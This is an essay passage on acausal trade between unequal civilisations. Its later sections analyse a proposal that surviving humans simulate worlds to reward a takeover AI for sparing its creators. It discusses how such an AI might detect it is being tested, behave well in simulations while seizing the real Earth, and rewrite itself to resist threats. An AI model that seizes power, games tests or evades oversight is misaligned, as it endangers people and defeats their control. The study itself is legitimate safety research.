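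A poor civilisation can also leave its side of the trade to its descendants. The masons may have one planet now and a hundred in ten thousand years, and the foresters may not mind when the forests grow. But the foresters' return then depends on the descendants' choices, which the present masons can't make for them. The masons may die out first, or their descendants may see no reason to carry out an old plan. If the descendants do become rich and skilled enough to be good partners, they may no longer be much weaker than the foresters, so we can learn little from this case about trade across a lasting gap.

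### Where the gains come from

Two civilisations can have different values and still gain nothing from trade. Suppose one values only paperclips and the other only staples. Each values the thousandth item as much as the first, and each can turn a kilogram of steel into a thousand of either. If each makes a thousand of what the other wants, both end up where they would have been without the exchange. If either has any doubt that the other will do its part, it should expect to lose by trading.

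Both can gain if they differ in how much of one goal they must give up to advance the other. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. The foresters and masons differ because of their planets, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* has an example in which the only source of gain is diminishing returns. Alice has 10 units of some resource and Bob has 5. Each unit anyone spends on Alice's goal advances it by one. Spending *x* units on Bob's goal in one region advances it by √(2*x*), so each extra unit there advances it less than the one before.

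Without trade, Alice scores 10 and Bob scores √10, or about 3.16. The last unit Bob spends in his own region adds little to his score, but the first unit Alice spent on his goal in hers would add a lot. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a rule explained below, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. Alice then scores about 11.3 and Bob about 3.84. Bob, who is poorer, spends more than three of his five units on Alice's goal, while Alice spends fewer than two of her ten on his.

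If Bob had only half a unit, then by the same calculation each of them would spend about 0.18 units on Bob's goal. Alice's gain would fall from 1.3 to 0.13, in proportion to Bob's wealth. Bob would still score about a fifth more than without trade.

Treutlein adds that someone who has been pursuing only her own goal can usually help someone else a little at almost no loss to herself. He credits this idea to the economist Robin Hanson, who called it "marginal charity". Some goals are also compatible. If one civilisation wants staples and another wants green objects, both can make green staples.

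But the returns have to diminish within each region, not across the universe as a whole. Suppose the foresters care less about each extra forest, wherever it stands, and believe a billion already exist. Ten more on a mason planet would then be worth almost nothing to them. If they care about the average quality of forests everywhere, an ordinary forest on a mason planet might even lower that average. Treutlein excludes both kinds of value from many of his results, because they make one region's contribution depend on what all the other regions contain.

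### A condition for trade

A simple condition combines payment, dependence and the work of finding a partner. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature.

Suppose the weaker side pays *r*, and each unit it pays is worth *k* to the stronger side. The stronger side pays *t*, and each unit is worth *m* to the weaker side. The stronger side also bears a fixed cost *c* for finding its partner and working out what that partner wants. Let *p* measure how much the weaker side's payment depends on the stronger side's, and let *q* measure how much the stronger side's payment depends on the weaker side's.

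The stronger side expects to gain if

*pkr* > *t* + *c*,

and the weaker side expects to gain if

*qmt* > *r*.

So *t* has to be more than *r*/(*qm*) and less than *pkr* − *c*. Terms that suit both sides exist only if

*pqkm* > 1 + *qmc*/*r*.

When *c* is zero and *k* and *m* are both 10, this becomes the earlier condition for the foresters and masons, that the product of the two dependences must exceed 1/100. The table shows the results when *k* and *m* are both 3.

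| Dependence each way | Fixed cost *c* | Weaker side pays *r* | Least the weaker side accepts | Most the stronger side will pay | Is trade possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.50 | Yes |
| **0.5** | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | No |
| **0.5** | 1 | 10 | 6.67 | 14.00 | Yes |
| **0.3** | 0 | 1 | 1.11 | 0.90 | No |
| **0.3** | 0 | 10 | 11.11 | 9.00 | No |

If there is no fixed cost, *r* drops out of the condition. A civilisation that can provide only a millionth as much gets a trade a millionth the size, and both sides still gain. With a fixed cost, the weaker side has to provide enough to make the search worthwhile. At a dependence of 0.5, *r* has to be more than 1.2 times *c*. Greater wealth can make up for a fixed cost but not for weak dependence, as the last two rows show.

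The argument that the weaker party is too poor to trade with therefore works only if the fixed costs of trade are high, and they could be. In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Buhler argues that the values of partners who don't share one's own may be so hard to predict that trade is impossible or very costly. But a civilisation with a whole galaxy might be able to study minds like the masons' using resources worth less than one planet. If there are 5,000 mason civilisations, one study could serve for all of them, and each one's share of those resources would be tiny. The masons also have to work out what the foresters want, which may be the greater obstacle for a civilisation with one planet.

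### Armstrong's rooms

In the condition above, each side gives a set amount or nothing. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, let the amount vary in a series of posts that began with *Acausal trade: Introduction* (2017). He imagines separate rooms, each of which may contain an agent. An agent can act only in its own room, and may give up some of what it wants there to help agents in other rooms. The agents never meet, and they may not know how many rooms there are, who is in them, or what the others want. Armstrong counts a deal as fair if both sides benefit equally. He leaves out infinite universes and bargains agents might have made before they existed.

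Suppose two agents are in separate rooms, and an agent that has already helped the other by *x* gives up *x* for each further unit of help. It then gives up almost nothing for the first bit of help, and *x*²/2 in total to help by *x*. If both agents certainly exist, each should help the other by 1. Each then gives up 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

Now suppose each thinks the other exists with probability *e*. Each should go on helping only until the next unit of help requires giving up *e*, so it helps by *e* and gives up *e*²/2 in total. With probability *e* the other agent exists and gives *e* in return, so the expected return is *e*² and the expected gain is *e*²/2. If *e* is one half, the gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it was when both were certain to exist. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". A partner who is less likely to exist is worth less, and it also offers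 less because it reasons in the same way.

The double decrease is discouraging for unequal civilisations, which are likely to doubt both that the other exists and that it will cooperate. But the expected gain in this model never falls to zero, however small *e* is, because the helper gives up almost nothing to provide the first bit of help. In the condition above, the helper gives up the same amount for every unit, so trade ends abruptly once dependence is too low. This model would also have a threshold if each agent had to give up a fixed amount before trading. For example, if each first had to spend 0.02 on working out what the other wants, trade would be worthwhile only when *e* was above 0.2.

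The two sides may also have different chances of existing. In *Acausal trade: full decision algorithms*, Armstrong considers agents who count another agent's goal only if that agent exists. Suppose civilisations like the masons certainly exist, but there is only a one in five chance that any civilisation as advanced as the foresters does. If the foresters exist, they know the masons do too, so under this rule they help the masons by 1 and give up 0.5. The masons discount the foresters' goal to a fifth, so they help by 0.2 and give up 0.02, which leaves the foresters with an overall loss of 0.3.

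Armstrong notes that some agents treat "no trade" as the default and will join only if they gain by it. The foresters would refuse the rule on that basis, but they could still trade. If they helped the masons by 0.5 and the masons helped them by 0.3, the foresters would gain 0.175 and the masons would expect to gain 0.055. So being rare doesn't exclude an advanced civilisation from trade, but the exchange has to be smaller on its side.

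### Buying at home or specialising

Soares doubts that trade between branches would be worthwhile. He imagines one branch in which people have survived the arrival of powerful AI, and another in which a paperclip maximiser has taken over. The people could offer to fill half their universe with paperclips in return for half of the maximiser's universe. But they could get just as much of what they value by using all their own resources for themselves, so any transaction costs would leave them worse off than not trading.

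If a unit of resources does as much at home as abroad, *k* and *m* are both 1. Then *pqkm* can't be more than 1, so there is no trade even if each side's choice depends perfectly on the other's. Soares also suspects that one large universe full of people is better than two half-sized ones, because people enjoy each other's company. A commenter replied that the benefit of extra company almost disappears once there are enough people, so two rooms with a trillion people each are nearly as good as one room with two trillion. If returns diminish this fast, people would gain from having a small share of many branches instead of all of one.

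The survivors would also have trouble knowing what to offer. AIs in other branches might want paperclips, gold obelisks or something else, and the survivors couldn't tell exactly which ones had taken over. They might have to produce a mixture of everything the AIs could plausibly want, most of it useless to any one AI. Soares allows that a deal might still work if transaction costs are low and returns diminish fast enough, but he thinks this looks doubtful and calls the whole subject guesswork.

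*Universes can specialize* is much more hopeful, because it allows universes to differ in what they are good at making. It imagines that someone here wants as many "widgets" as possible, but our universe is better suited to making "diamonds". Other universes, perhaps not even made of atoms, may be far better places to make widgets. An advanced civilisation could simulate other universes to learn what people there want, and then make whatever its own universe is relatively best at making. The people who want diamonds don't have to be the ones who make the widgets, so someone who makes diamonds in effect earns credit that she can spend anywhere. The essay concludes that if this kind of trade works well, our universe will be filled mostly with diamonds.

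Anthony DiGiovanni and Emery Cooper, who have both studied the subject, comment briefly in the essay. DiGiovanni's impression was that others in the field already accepted specialisation as the default, though there might be reasons to depart from it. Cooper thought that universes with different physical laws might well specialise heavily, but also expected compromises to matter. Many values concern groups of complex minds, so the same group could satisfy several of them at once. Some values may also require variety within each universe.

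Other readers questioned whether such trade could happen at all. One objected that what other universes produce is a fixed background that nothing done here can change. This is the causal decision theorist's objection again, which the essay's author answered with Newcomb's problem. The same reader argued that a kind of natural selection among societies would make those that give up their own rewards for distant ones very rare. That could be true while rivals still compete for the same planets, but it is less convincing once a society has secured its region and could make diamonds without being overrun.

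Another reader pointed out that most minds might converge on similar values. The essay accepts that they would then have nothing to trade. So the convergence that would help unequal civilisations reason alike could also remove their motive to trade, unless they converged only in how they decide and not in what they want.

We also have a reason to expect civilisations to be good at making what they already value, since their surroundings probably helped to shape their values. People who love forests are more likely to come from wet planets than from dry ones. If so, a more realistic example would swap the foresters' and masons' planets, and moving production abroad would then waste resources. Diminishing returns could still give them something to exchange, but the tenfold advantage in the original example would be gone.

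Specialisation would let a weaker party trade because of where it lives, but competition may leave it with little of the gain. *Universes can specialize* gives the example of Alice, who badly wants a particular QR code placed somewhere in your universe. Others in your universe could make the code too, so competition would bring the price down to the cost of making it. The masons would be better placed if they were alone in their region and the foresters wanted something there in particular. If the foresters would be equally happy with forests anywhere, the masons would compete with every civilisation that has wet planets.

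### Dividing the gains

When trade is possible, a range of terms would usually suit both sides. In the first row of the table, the stronger side could give anything between 0.67 and 1.50. The parties can't haggle, so each has to work out alone which terms the other will expect.

The best-known answer is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Each side's gain is measured from its disagreement point, which is what it gets if the two sides don't reach a bargain. In the first row of the table, the product is (1.5 − *t*) × (1.5*t* − 1), which is greatest when *t* is about 1.08. The stronger side then expects to gain 0.42 and the weaker 0.63, each in its own units. Nobody has to decide how many monuments are worth one forest, because changing either side's units leaves *t* the same.

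Treutlein thinks this rule could be a Schelling point, an answer that people who can't communicate would each choose because it stands out. It is the only rule with four plausible properties:

- Neither side could gain more without the other losing.
- The units in which each side measures its goals make no difference.
- Swapping the names of the parties makes no difference.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

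Two people reach the same terms if they take turns making offers and each refusal carries a tiny chance of ending the talks. The main alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides the gains in proportion to the most each side could have hoped for. Treutlein argues against it partly because searches for academic work on Nash's rule find over ten times as many papers. He concedes that Nash's fame may partly explain the gap.

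That evidence is about human economists, so it is a poor guide to what a civilisation a million years ahead of us would choose. The foresters may know a better rule, but they would also know that the masons can't use a rule they haven't thought of, so a simple one may still suit an unequal pair.

The rule also has to leave both sides better off. Oesterheld suggested that everyone maximise a sum of all the parties' goals, after rescaling each goal by how much it varies between outcomes. Treutlein gives a two-player case where this leaves one player at −1 and the other at 3, when each would have had 0 without a compromise. The losing player would have no reason to take part, even if the rescaling seemed fair.

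### What happens without a deal

Contact matters most through its effect on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. If the foresters can easily conquer the masons, they get the use of both regions without a deal, and no bargain can improve on that. If they can't reach the masons, they get only what they can grow at home, so there is room for a bargain. The second premise of the ant objection, that the stronger party can take whatever the weaker has, is therefore a claim about the disagreement point.

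It isn't obvious what counts as disagreement when nobody is negotiating. The natural choice is for each side to pursue only its own goals, as Armstrong's agents do when they see nothing to gain. But a party could adopt a more harmful default to get better terms, which would make the bargain partly a response to a threat.

Fixed costs also affect the terms. In the first row of the table, suppose the foresters had to spend 0.5 on studying the masons. The most they could pay would fall from 1.50 to 1.00, and Nash's rule would set *t* at about 0.83, so the masons would bear half of the cost through worse terms. The masons can't observe this cost, but if they didn't allow for it and held out for 1.08, the foresters would lose by trading and would do better never to start the research.

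Nash's rule also gives each player equal weight, however many planets it has. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players share the same values and a third has different ones. If the three divide a gain of one unit, the rule gives two thirds of it to the pair's values. If the 1,000 forester and 5,000 mason civilisations from the last section could divide their gain freely, the rule would give five sixths of it to the masons' values.

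The foresters could object that this rewards the masons for being numerous. A weighted version of the rule raises each side's gain to a power before multiplying, and the powers could be proportional to each side's resources. The foresters have 100,000 of the 120,000 planets, so they would then get five sixths of the gain instead. Treutlein says the size of each party's contribution should matter for fairness, but the standard properties don't account for it.

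The weaker side still has a reason to trade when the weights are unequal. In the first row of the table, giving the stronger side five sixths of the weight would reduce what it gives from 1.08 to 0.81, and the weaker side would expect to gain 0.21. But the two sides must agree on the weights. If the masons set them by counting civilisations and the foresters by counting planets, each may wait for terms the other never offers.

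### Committing before the other side

Each side also has a reason to commit early to accepting only the terms that suit it best. Suppose the masons resolve to plant forests only if the foresters give 1.45 in return, almost the most the foresters could accept. If the foresters treat this as settled, they will agree, because they gain 0.05 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. The foresters would likewise prefer to commit to giving no more than 0.70. If both sides make such commitments, there is no trade. The two sides are in a commitment race, in which each tries to commit before it has to take account of the other's commitment.

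When the two sides are out of contact, neither literally moves first, but a side can effectively do so by deciding without working out what the other will do. This may favour the less sophisticated side. The masons can't calculate the foresters' response in detail, so they may settle on a demand without considering it. The foresters can easily predict that demand, and as in the "agent simulates predictor" problem, this ability hurts them if they treat the predicted demand as fixed.

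Treutlein, citing earlier work by Daniel Kokotajlo, points out that an agent can't simply form beliefs about the other side and then choose, because what it infers may depend on how it has committed itself to respond. In a comment on a draft, which Treutlein quotes, Max Daniel says this is connected to some of his own reasons for doubting that such cooperation has practical implications for people.

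The foresters have a good reason to refuse. The masons ask for 1.45 only because they expect the foresters to give in. If the foresters have a policy of refusing such demands, and the masons can predict this, the masons do better to ask for less. The foresters lose only 0.05 by refusing, and the same policy would protect them against every other civilisation that might make similar demands.

The foresters don't have to refuse the demand for 1.45 every time. If they paid it and the masons planted their forests, the masons would expect to gain about 1.18. If the foresters agreed only half the time, that would fall to 0.59, less than the 0.63 the masons would get under Nash's rule. The masons would then have no reason to make the demand, and an honest disagreement about what is fair wouldn't always prevent a trade.

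Refusal works less well against a civilisation that is stubborn by nature and would make the same demand whatever the foresters' policy was. By refusing, the foresters would lose a small gain without changing the demand. But a stubborn demand is also risky for the masons if they don't know how much the foresters can give. If the foresters had spent 0.5 on research, they could give at most 1.00, and a demand for 1.45 would end the trade even if they were willing to accept it.

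The masons' commitment also has to be conditional, because the foresters have no reason to give anything to a civilisation that cooperates unconditionally. To hold out for 1.45, the masons have to be able to tell whether the foresters will give it, yet not know or not care that the foresters would refuse. A civilisation that predicts badly may easily ignore a refusal, but it will also struggle to know when the foresters have met its demand.

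## Rewarding the stronger party through simulations

The masons can hold out for better terms only while the foresters can't reach them. Once the foresters have the masons in their power, a third party has to make sparing the masons worthwhile. The most detailed plan for this comes from people who fear that an AI will take over the world. In their plan, the stronger party is the AI and the weaker party is the people who built it. The third party is the survivors in other worlds, such as other branches, where people created superintelligent AI and kept control of it. These survivors would later simulate worlds like their own past and reward the simulated AIs that spared their creators. An AI that really had taken over would then have to consider that it might be one of the simulated ones.

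### From deterrence to an offer

Rolf Nelson proposed an early version of this idea in 2007 on SL4, an online mailing list. He imagined that in 2040 people either invent a friendly AI or accidentally release a rogue one that wants only to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places. If a friendly AI would simulate rogue ones, a rogue AI couldn't be sure that what it saw was real. Nelson claimed only a low chance that this would deter it. Others in the discussion turned his deterrent into a form of cooperation, in which friendly and rogue AIs all simulate one another and nobody has the advantage of moving first.

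The 2007 blog post *Things that could go wrong* calls the idea only a possible last line of defence. The first failure it lists is an AI that destroys the world before considering whether it is in a simulation. *Message to Any Future AI* tells the AI directly that it is probably inside a test of its benevolence, and that there may be any number of further simulations outside that one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture". Anthropic reasoning is about what an observer should infer from its own existence and situation. In Bostrom's sense, an AI is captured if it thinks it may well be in a simulation and therefore tries to please whoever might be running it.

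David Matolcsi worked out a fuller proposal on LessWrong in 2024. The survivors would simulate many societies on the verge of building a powerful AI. The simulations would have to be good enough to deceive a "young" AI, one that had just taken over and hadn't yet built anything much cleverer than itself. To earn the reward, the young AI would have to prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people otherwise unharmed, and then rewrite its own code so that it would let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it did all this, the survivors would give it ten real planets, and otherwise it could expect at most a computer to run on.

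The AI has to bind itself by rewriting itself before it becomes much more intelligent or better informed. A real AI would grow more confident that it was real as it spread through space, because nobody would bother to simulate so much, but by then it would already be bound. Similarly, the remedy for the "agent simulates predictor" problem is for the stronger party to decide before it works out too much. The survivors don't share the keepers' problem with legibility, because they are advanced enough to check whether the AI has bound itself.

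### What the survivors have to pay

Suppose the AI cares only about how many planets it can fill with paperclips, and values each planet equally. By sparing people, it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. If *s* is the probability that it is in a simulation, it should spare people when 10*s* > 1 − *s*, which means *s* > 1/11.

The survivors can apparently make *s* as high as they like by running more simulations. But they also have to pay for each one. Let *w* be the weight of the worlds in which people survive and keep control, as a share of all the worlds that build such an AI. Suppose the survivors in each of those worlds run *N* simulations and offer *R* planets in each. For every AI that really takes over, there are *wN*/(1 − *w*) simulated ones, so sparing people is the better choice when

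*N* × *R* > (1 − *w*)/*w*.

The left side is the total number of planets the survivors hand over in each of their worlds. If they survive in half of all worlds, they have to hand over just over one planet. If they survive in one world in a hundred, they have to hand over more than 99.

Running a million simulations doesn't help if the total reward is too small. Suppose *w* is 1/100 and the survivors divide 50 planets among a million simulations. A young AI should be about 99.99% sure that it is in one of them. But sparing people would gain it only 1/20,000 of a planet, while taking the Earth has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of gaining it a whole planet, so it should still take the Earth.

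This is why Soares and others, in the comments on Matolcsi's proposal, said that the number of simulations made no difference. An updateless agent compares policies across all the worlds together, so it doesn't need to estimate whether it is in a simulation. Here it would refuse, because accepting would mean giving up 99 planets to gain 50. It would accept an offer of more than 99, even if the survivors relied on accurate predictions of its behaviour instead of simulations.

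Matolcsi agreed about agents of that kind, but he doubted that the first AI to seize power would be one. It might follow causal decision theory, as he thinks many people do, and so give up nothing for a reward that its choice couldn't cause. Inside a simulation, however, its good behaviour does cause the survivors to reward it, so they can influence it by running simulations but not by merely predicting it. The AI might also ignore small chances of large prizes, as people often do. Offering it ten planets in each of a million simulations would then persuade it more easily than offering ten million planets in one, and running the extra simulations should take few resources compared with the prize.

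The number also matters if the AI has a limited goal, such as staying alive. Matolcsi suggested asking it to hand over power to a successor that shared human values and would protect it. In a simulation, the survivors would guarantee its survival if it did this, give it a 50% chance if it only spared people, and give it at most 25% if it harmed them needlessly. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90% chance of being in a simulation, and would be safe in reality whatever it did. Its overall chance of survival would be 100% if it handed over power, 55% if it only spared people, and at most 32.5% if it harmed them, so it should hand over everything. Matolcsi later accepted that this was less promising than he had thought, because an AI so easily influenced by simulations would get demands from other simulators too.

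### Which of Soares's objections still apply

Soares had already argued against several plans of this kind in 2022. In one, people ask the AI for half the universe and promise to use part of that half to simulate and reward it. If they returned 1% of the universe, as Soares supposed, an AI that accepted would have 0.51 of a universe's worth of paperclips, and one that refused would have 1. This objection defeats that plan, since people can't return more than the AI has given them. Matolcsi avoids it by having the survivors reward the AI with resources from worlds it never controlled, and by asking for one planet instead of half the universe.

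Another plan was to train an AI in ever more complex games, so that it would never be sure it had reached the real world. Soares replied that the AI would be able to tell, because reality contains far more computing power than people could put into a game, and the AI could check this by solving problems that need a lot of it. Reality would also be the first world with a convincing explanation of how the AI came to exist. A real stock market might also react to superhumanly clever trades in ways nobody could fake without simulating many human minds.

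These are good reasons to think that people couldn't deceive an AI with present technology, but the survivors would have the resources of many galaxies and would need to deceive only a young AI. If necessary, they could use real planets with artificial skies. Matolcsi also makes the reward conditional on the AI not testing whether it is in a simulation before it binds itself. Testing is then the same gamble as taking the Earth, because the AI keeps one planet if its world is real and loses ten if it is simulated. But if a young AI could recognise reality without a test, it could behave well in every simulation and still take the real Earth.

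Soares also asked why simulators would reward kindness to people. They might prefer an AI that was good at achieving its own goals, or one that made corkscrews. Matolcsi's version partly answers this. A young AI that finds itself on Earth just after taking over would probably suspect that descendants of life on Earth were running the simulation, and human descendants would have a particular reason to care what happens there. A commenter suggested that the descendants of crows or of extinct relatives of crocodiles might control more worlds than people do, and might have demands of their own. Matolcsi doubted that they would care much about their less intelligent relatives here, whereas some human survivors would remember fearing for their families. An AI could also pursue many of these rewards while sparing the Earth, for example by making corkscrews on other planets.

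One of Soares's objections to trade between branches is that the survivors wouldn't know whether to offer paperclips, obelisks or something else. Simulations help with this because the survivors can see what each simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly. No surviving world needs to simulate every possible AI. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely goals and each surviving world picks one at random. An AI with any particular goal then takes over in a thousandth of the lost worlds and is rewarded in a thousandth of the surviving ones, so the ratio between its losses and gains is the same as if there were only one goal.

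Soares argued that the survivors' simulations would be spread over too many AIs that never really existed, but withdrew this after a private discussion with Matolcsi. He agreed that an AI should accept the deal if it could find no difference between the goals of real AIs and simulated ones, but he still thought the disguise unnecessary. Instead of hiding from an AI and giving it two stars if it left one to the people who built it, an advanced civilisation that met the AI could openly buy the people, or stored copies of their minds, for one star and give them a second star to live on. On that view, what happened to the people would depend on who bought them and why.

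A commenter suggested that the survivors could also leave the AI out by simulating worlds in which people are about to die, then taking those people out to live in the survivors' own world. That might take fewer resources than paying for a planet elsewhere. The survivors have a reason to pay the AI only if they want something that such a rescue can't provide, such as the continued life of the original people on the original Earth. Matolcsi wants that, and would pay only two planets instead of ten for an AI that killed everyone but kept running copies of their minds.

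### When the stronger party runs simulations of its own

An AI that won could run simulations too. A commenter pointed out that if the AI wins in far more worlds than people do, it needs far fewer simulations in each to outnumber theirs. Suppose people survive in one world in a thousand and run a million simulations there. That averages 1,000 simulations per world. If the AI runs 100,000 in every world it wins, and ignores people's wishes in all of them, a young AI should put the chance that it is in a human simulation at about 1%.

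This works against an AI that considers only where it probably is. If the AI counts planets instead, simulations that offer it nothing don't affect its decision. Sparing the Earth still loses it one planet if it is real and gains it whatever the survivors offer if it is in one of their simulations. To change its younger self's decision, the AI would have to offer planets for taking the Earth, and Matolcsi replied that it would find it hard to outbid people who care about the Earth more than it does. It would also have no reason to try if the survivors' offer exceeds (1 − *w*)/*w*, because sparing the Earth would then be a profitable trade.

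The reply is weaker for an AI that only wants its copies to survive. It could conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and let every copy live. Matolcsi said he didn't know whether it would prefer this to handing power to people, but he thought it would still spare the Earth because doing so would take so little from it.

The commenter also compared the arrangement to a dispute over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win a fight, she might still give Bob a small share to avoid it, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Being able to run simulations after a victory shouldn't make his share bigger. This seems right for an AI that values every planet equally, and it explains why the weaker party can't get half the universe but may get one planet. Another reader thought that any AI open to such arguments would fall for any swindler who promised it a huge reward,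 and so would never take over. But an AI that calculates correctly is accepting a trade that gives it more planets on average, if it is right about what the survivors will do.

### The cost of delay

If the AI spares humanity, the planet may be a small part of what it gives up. The fastest way to settle space might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. If sparing people slows the AI down, it loses every galaxy that moves out of reach in the meantime. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Rival civilisations could make the loss larger by settling space first. Matolcsi reasons that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, because closer ones would already have reached the Earth. He puts the loss from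 a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million.

If a star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of what the AI could reach, the AI could still lose 10¹⁶ star systems by waiting a year, so ten planets would not compensate it. The table shows how much the survivors would have to give the AI in each of their worlds, assuming that all the worlds are the same size and that the AI values every part of the universe equally.

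| Share of worlds with survivors | Payment if the AI gives up only one planet | Payment if it also loses a year |
|---|---|---|
| **1 in 2** | More than 1 planet | More than 1 part in 100 million |
| **1 in 10** | More than 9 planets | More than 9 parts in 100 million |
| **1 in 100** | More than 99 planets | About 1 part in a million |
| **1 in a million** | About a million planets | About 1 part in 100 |

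Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their families to raise around one part in ten million. That would just compensate an AI for a year's delay if people survive in a tenth of worlds, but not if they survive in a hundredth. Soares thinks people could survive in as few as 2⁻⁷⁵ of worlds, which would be too few to trade for even one star. But the delay might be much shorter than a year, because a careful AI would want time to think before sending out probes it might lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars.

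The AI would also have to give up the most when it is least secure. While it is still taking over, the people it spares might build a rival, and it could lose everything to that rival. Matolcsi would reduce the AI's reward for each person it kills, but he concedes that no such deduction would matter to an AI that could improve its chance of winning with weapons of mass destruction. His proposal protects people who survive the takeover better than those who obstruct it.

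### Creating beings in order to test them

A convincing simulation of a society under threat might contain billions of people who can suffer. Matolcsi's rule is that everyone the survivors create should end up glad to have existed. He would prefer the simulated people not to be conscious, or to be played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If the AI could detect either, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make up for what they had been through.

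The survivors can't use the same solution for the AI. If they refused on principle to simulate a conscious AI, any AI that knew it was conscious would know that it was real, and would have no reason to spare anyone. So the survivors have to create AIs that may be able to suffer, and Matolcsi thinks they would owe something even to those that failed the test. This leaves a gap in the protection, because an AI that was always miserable could infer that nobody with Matolcsi's principles would have simulated it. The survivors also couldn't acceptably reward a cruel AI by fulfilling its goals, though they might find a substitute that it liked equally well.

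The survivors could avoid creating anyone if they could predict what an AI would do without simulating it in detail. But only an AI that accepts a non-causal decision theory would respond to such a prediction. Matolcsi hopes to influence AIs that follow causal decision theory, and they have to believe that the simulations exist.

### Threats and offers

Nelson's plan was a deterrent, and logical decision theorists are supposed to ignore deterrents that are threats. A threat is a commitment to leave the other party worse off unless it complies, even though carrying this out would also harm the threatener. An offer is a promise to leave the other party better off than if the proposer had done nothing, if it does what the proposer wants.

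A causal decision theorist gives in to a believable threat if she would lose less by complying than by being punished. A logical decision theorist considers how her policy affects the number of threats she receives. Suppose she would lose 4 by complying and 10 by being punished. If she always complies, she loses 4 to everyone who might threaten her. If she always refuses, people who can predict this have no reason to threaten her, and she loses 10 only to those who go ahead anyway. Refusing is better as long as fewer than 40% of the people who might threaten her would go ahead anyway.

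People disagree about how to treat stubborn AIs. In one discussion of Nelson's plan, a reader pointed out that before a rogue AI first looked at the world, it could rewrite itself to be unable to understand threats of punishment. Anyone who simulated it would see this and have no reason to threaten it. Another reader answered that if the simulators intended to punish it anyway, the AI might foresee that and leave itself unchanged. This is a commitment race like the one between the foresters and masons, and it is just as unclear who would win.

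Soares thinks that a logical decision theorist should refuse even then, because a policy of giving in to stubborn people would lead others to make themselves stubborn on purpose, so the 40% in the example isn't fixed. He allows an exception if nobody else would be encouraged to copy them, and he is less sure about creatures that evolved to be vindictive and didn't choose it. He adds that people who threaten an AI because it might work don't count as stubborn. To count, they would have to carry out the punishment even if they knew that it had never had any chance of working.

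Soares gives the example of an AI that cares only about its own reward signal, which runs from 0 to 1. The survivors simulate it many times and set the signal to 0 in every copy that betrays people. Soares calls this a threat and expects the AI to ignore it. He says that if the AI gives in, there will be many copies with an average reward of about 0.5, and if it refuses, there will probably be only one copy, with a reward of 1.

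Matolcsi denies that his proposal is a threat, and for a paperclip maximiser he is right. Simulating it destroys no paperclips, so if it refuses, it loses nothing compared with the survivors doing nothing. An AI that wants to survive is a harder case. Matolcsi says every simulated copy would gain from being created, and even a 25% chance of survival is better than never existing. But if an AI expected to be safe in reality and now thinks it is probably in a simulation, its chance of surviving a refusal has fallen from near certainty to 32.5%. If it judges by that comparison, the survivors have threatened it, and a logical decision theorist who refuses threats would take the Earth.

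## Agreeing before knowing which side one will be on

The survivors in Matolcsi's plan give up resources because they care about people in worlds that failed. They may also have a reason similar to the one people have for buying insurance. A civilisation that doesn't yet know whether it will end up strong or ruined could benefit from a policy of helping the ruined if it turns out strong, so long as others in its position do the same.

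Suppose a thousand young civilisations, none of which can ever reach another, are about to build powerful AIs. Each has an even chance of keeping control of its AI and going on to own a million planets. Otherwise the AI kills everyone and takes the planets itself. Now suppose there is a policy under which every civilisation that succeeds gives ten planets to the kind of AI that has taken over somewhere else, and that AI leaves its creators one planet. Nearly everyone would prefer this policy, because a civilisation that succeeds still has 999,990 planets, and one that fails lives on one planet instead of dying.

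The bargain is still bad for a civilisation that values all planets equally, since it gives up ten to get one. It suits a civilisation that cares more than ten times as much about the one planet where its people are still alive as about one more planet among a million.

A ruined civilisation has nothing to offer by the time it is due to receive resources. Its contribution was the chance that it would be the one giving them. If the argument works, the first premise of the ant objection doesn't rule out trade with any civilisation that might have become strong. The argument doesn't extend to ants, which never had a chance of owning planets and couldn't follow the policy if they did.

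### A coin that has already landed

The difficulty is that the strong civilisation has to honour the agreement after it learns that it is the stronger side. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) presents the same problem in a simpler form. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you will never meet Omega again. The question is whether you should pay.

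Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed, paying loses $100. Someone who knew about the offer in advance could have signed a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out by supposing that the player hears about the game only after the toss.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theorists should refuse to pay. Paying can't change how the coin landed, and it isn't evidence of a better outcome either, because the agent already knows she isn't getting the prize. Updateless decision theorists pay, because paying looked best before the toss. The insurance policy therefore requires more of the stronger party than most of the trades considered so far, since an evidential decision theorist will cooperate with her copy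 but won't pay Omega.

One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin lands heads and Omega says it would have given you $10,000, except that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since heads and tails are equally likely, you should want to be that sort of person, which means paying when Omega asks. Another reader answered that the two cases are no longer equally likely because the coin has already landed, and the two readers disagree about whether that matters.

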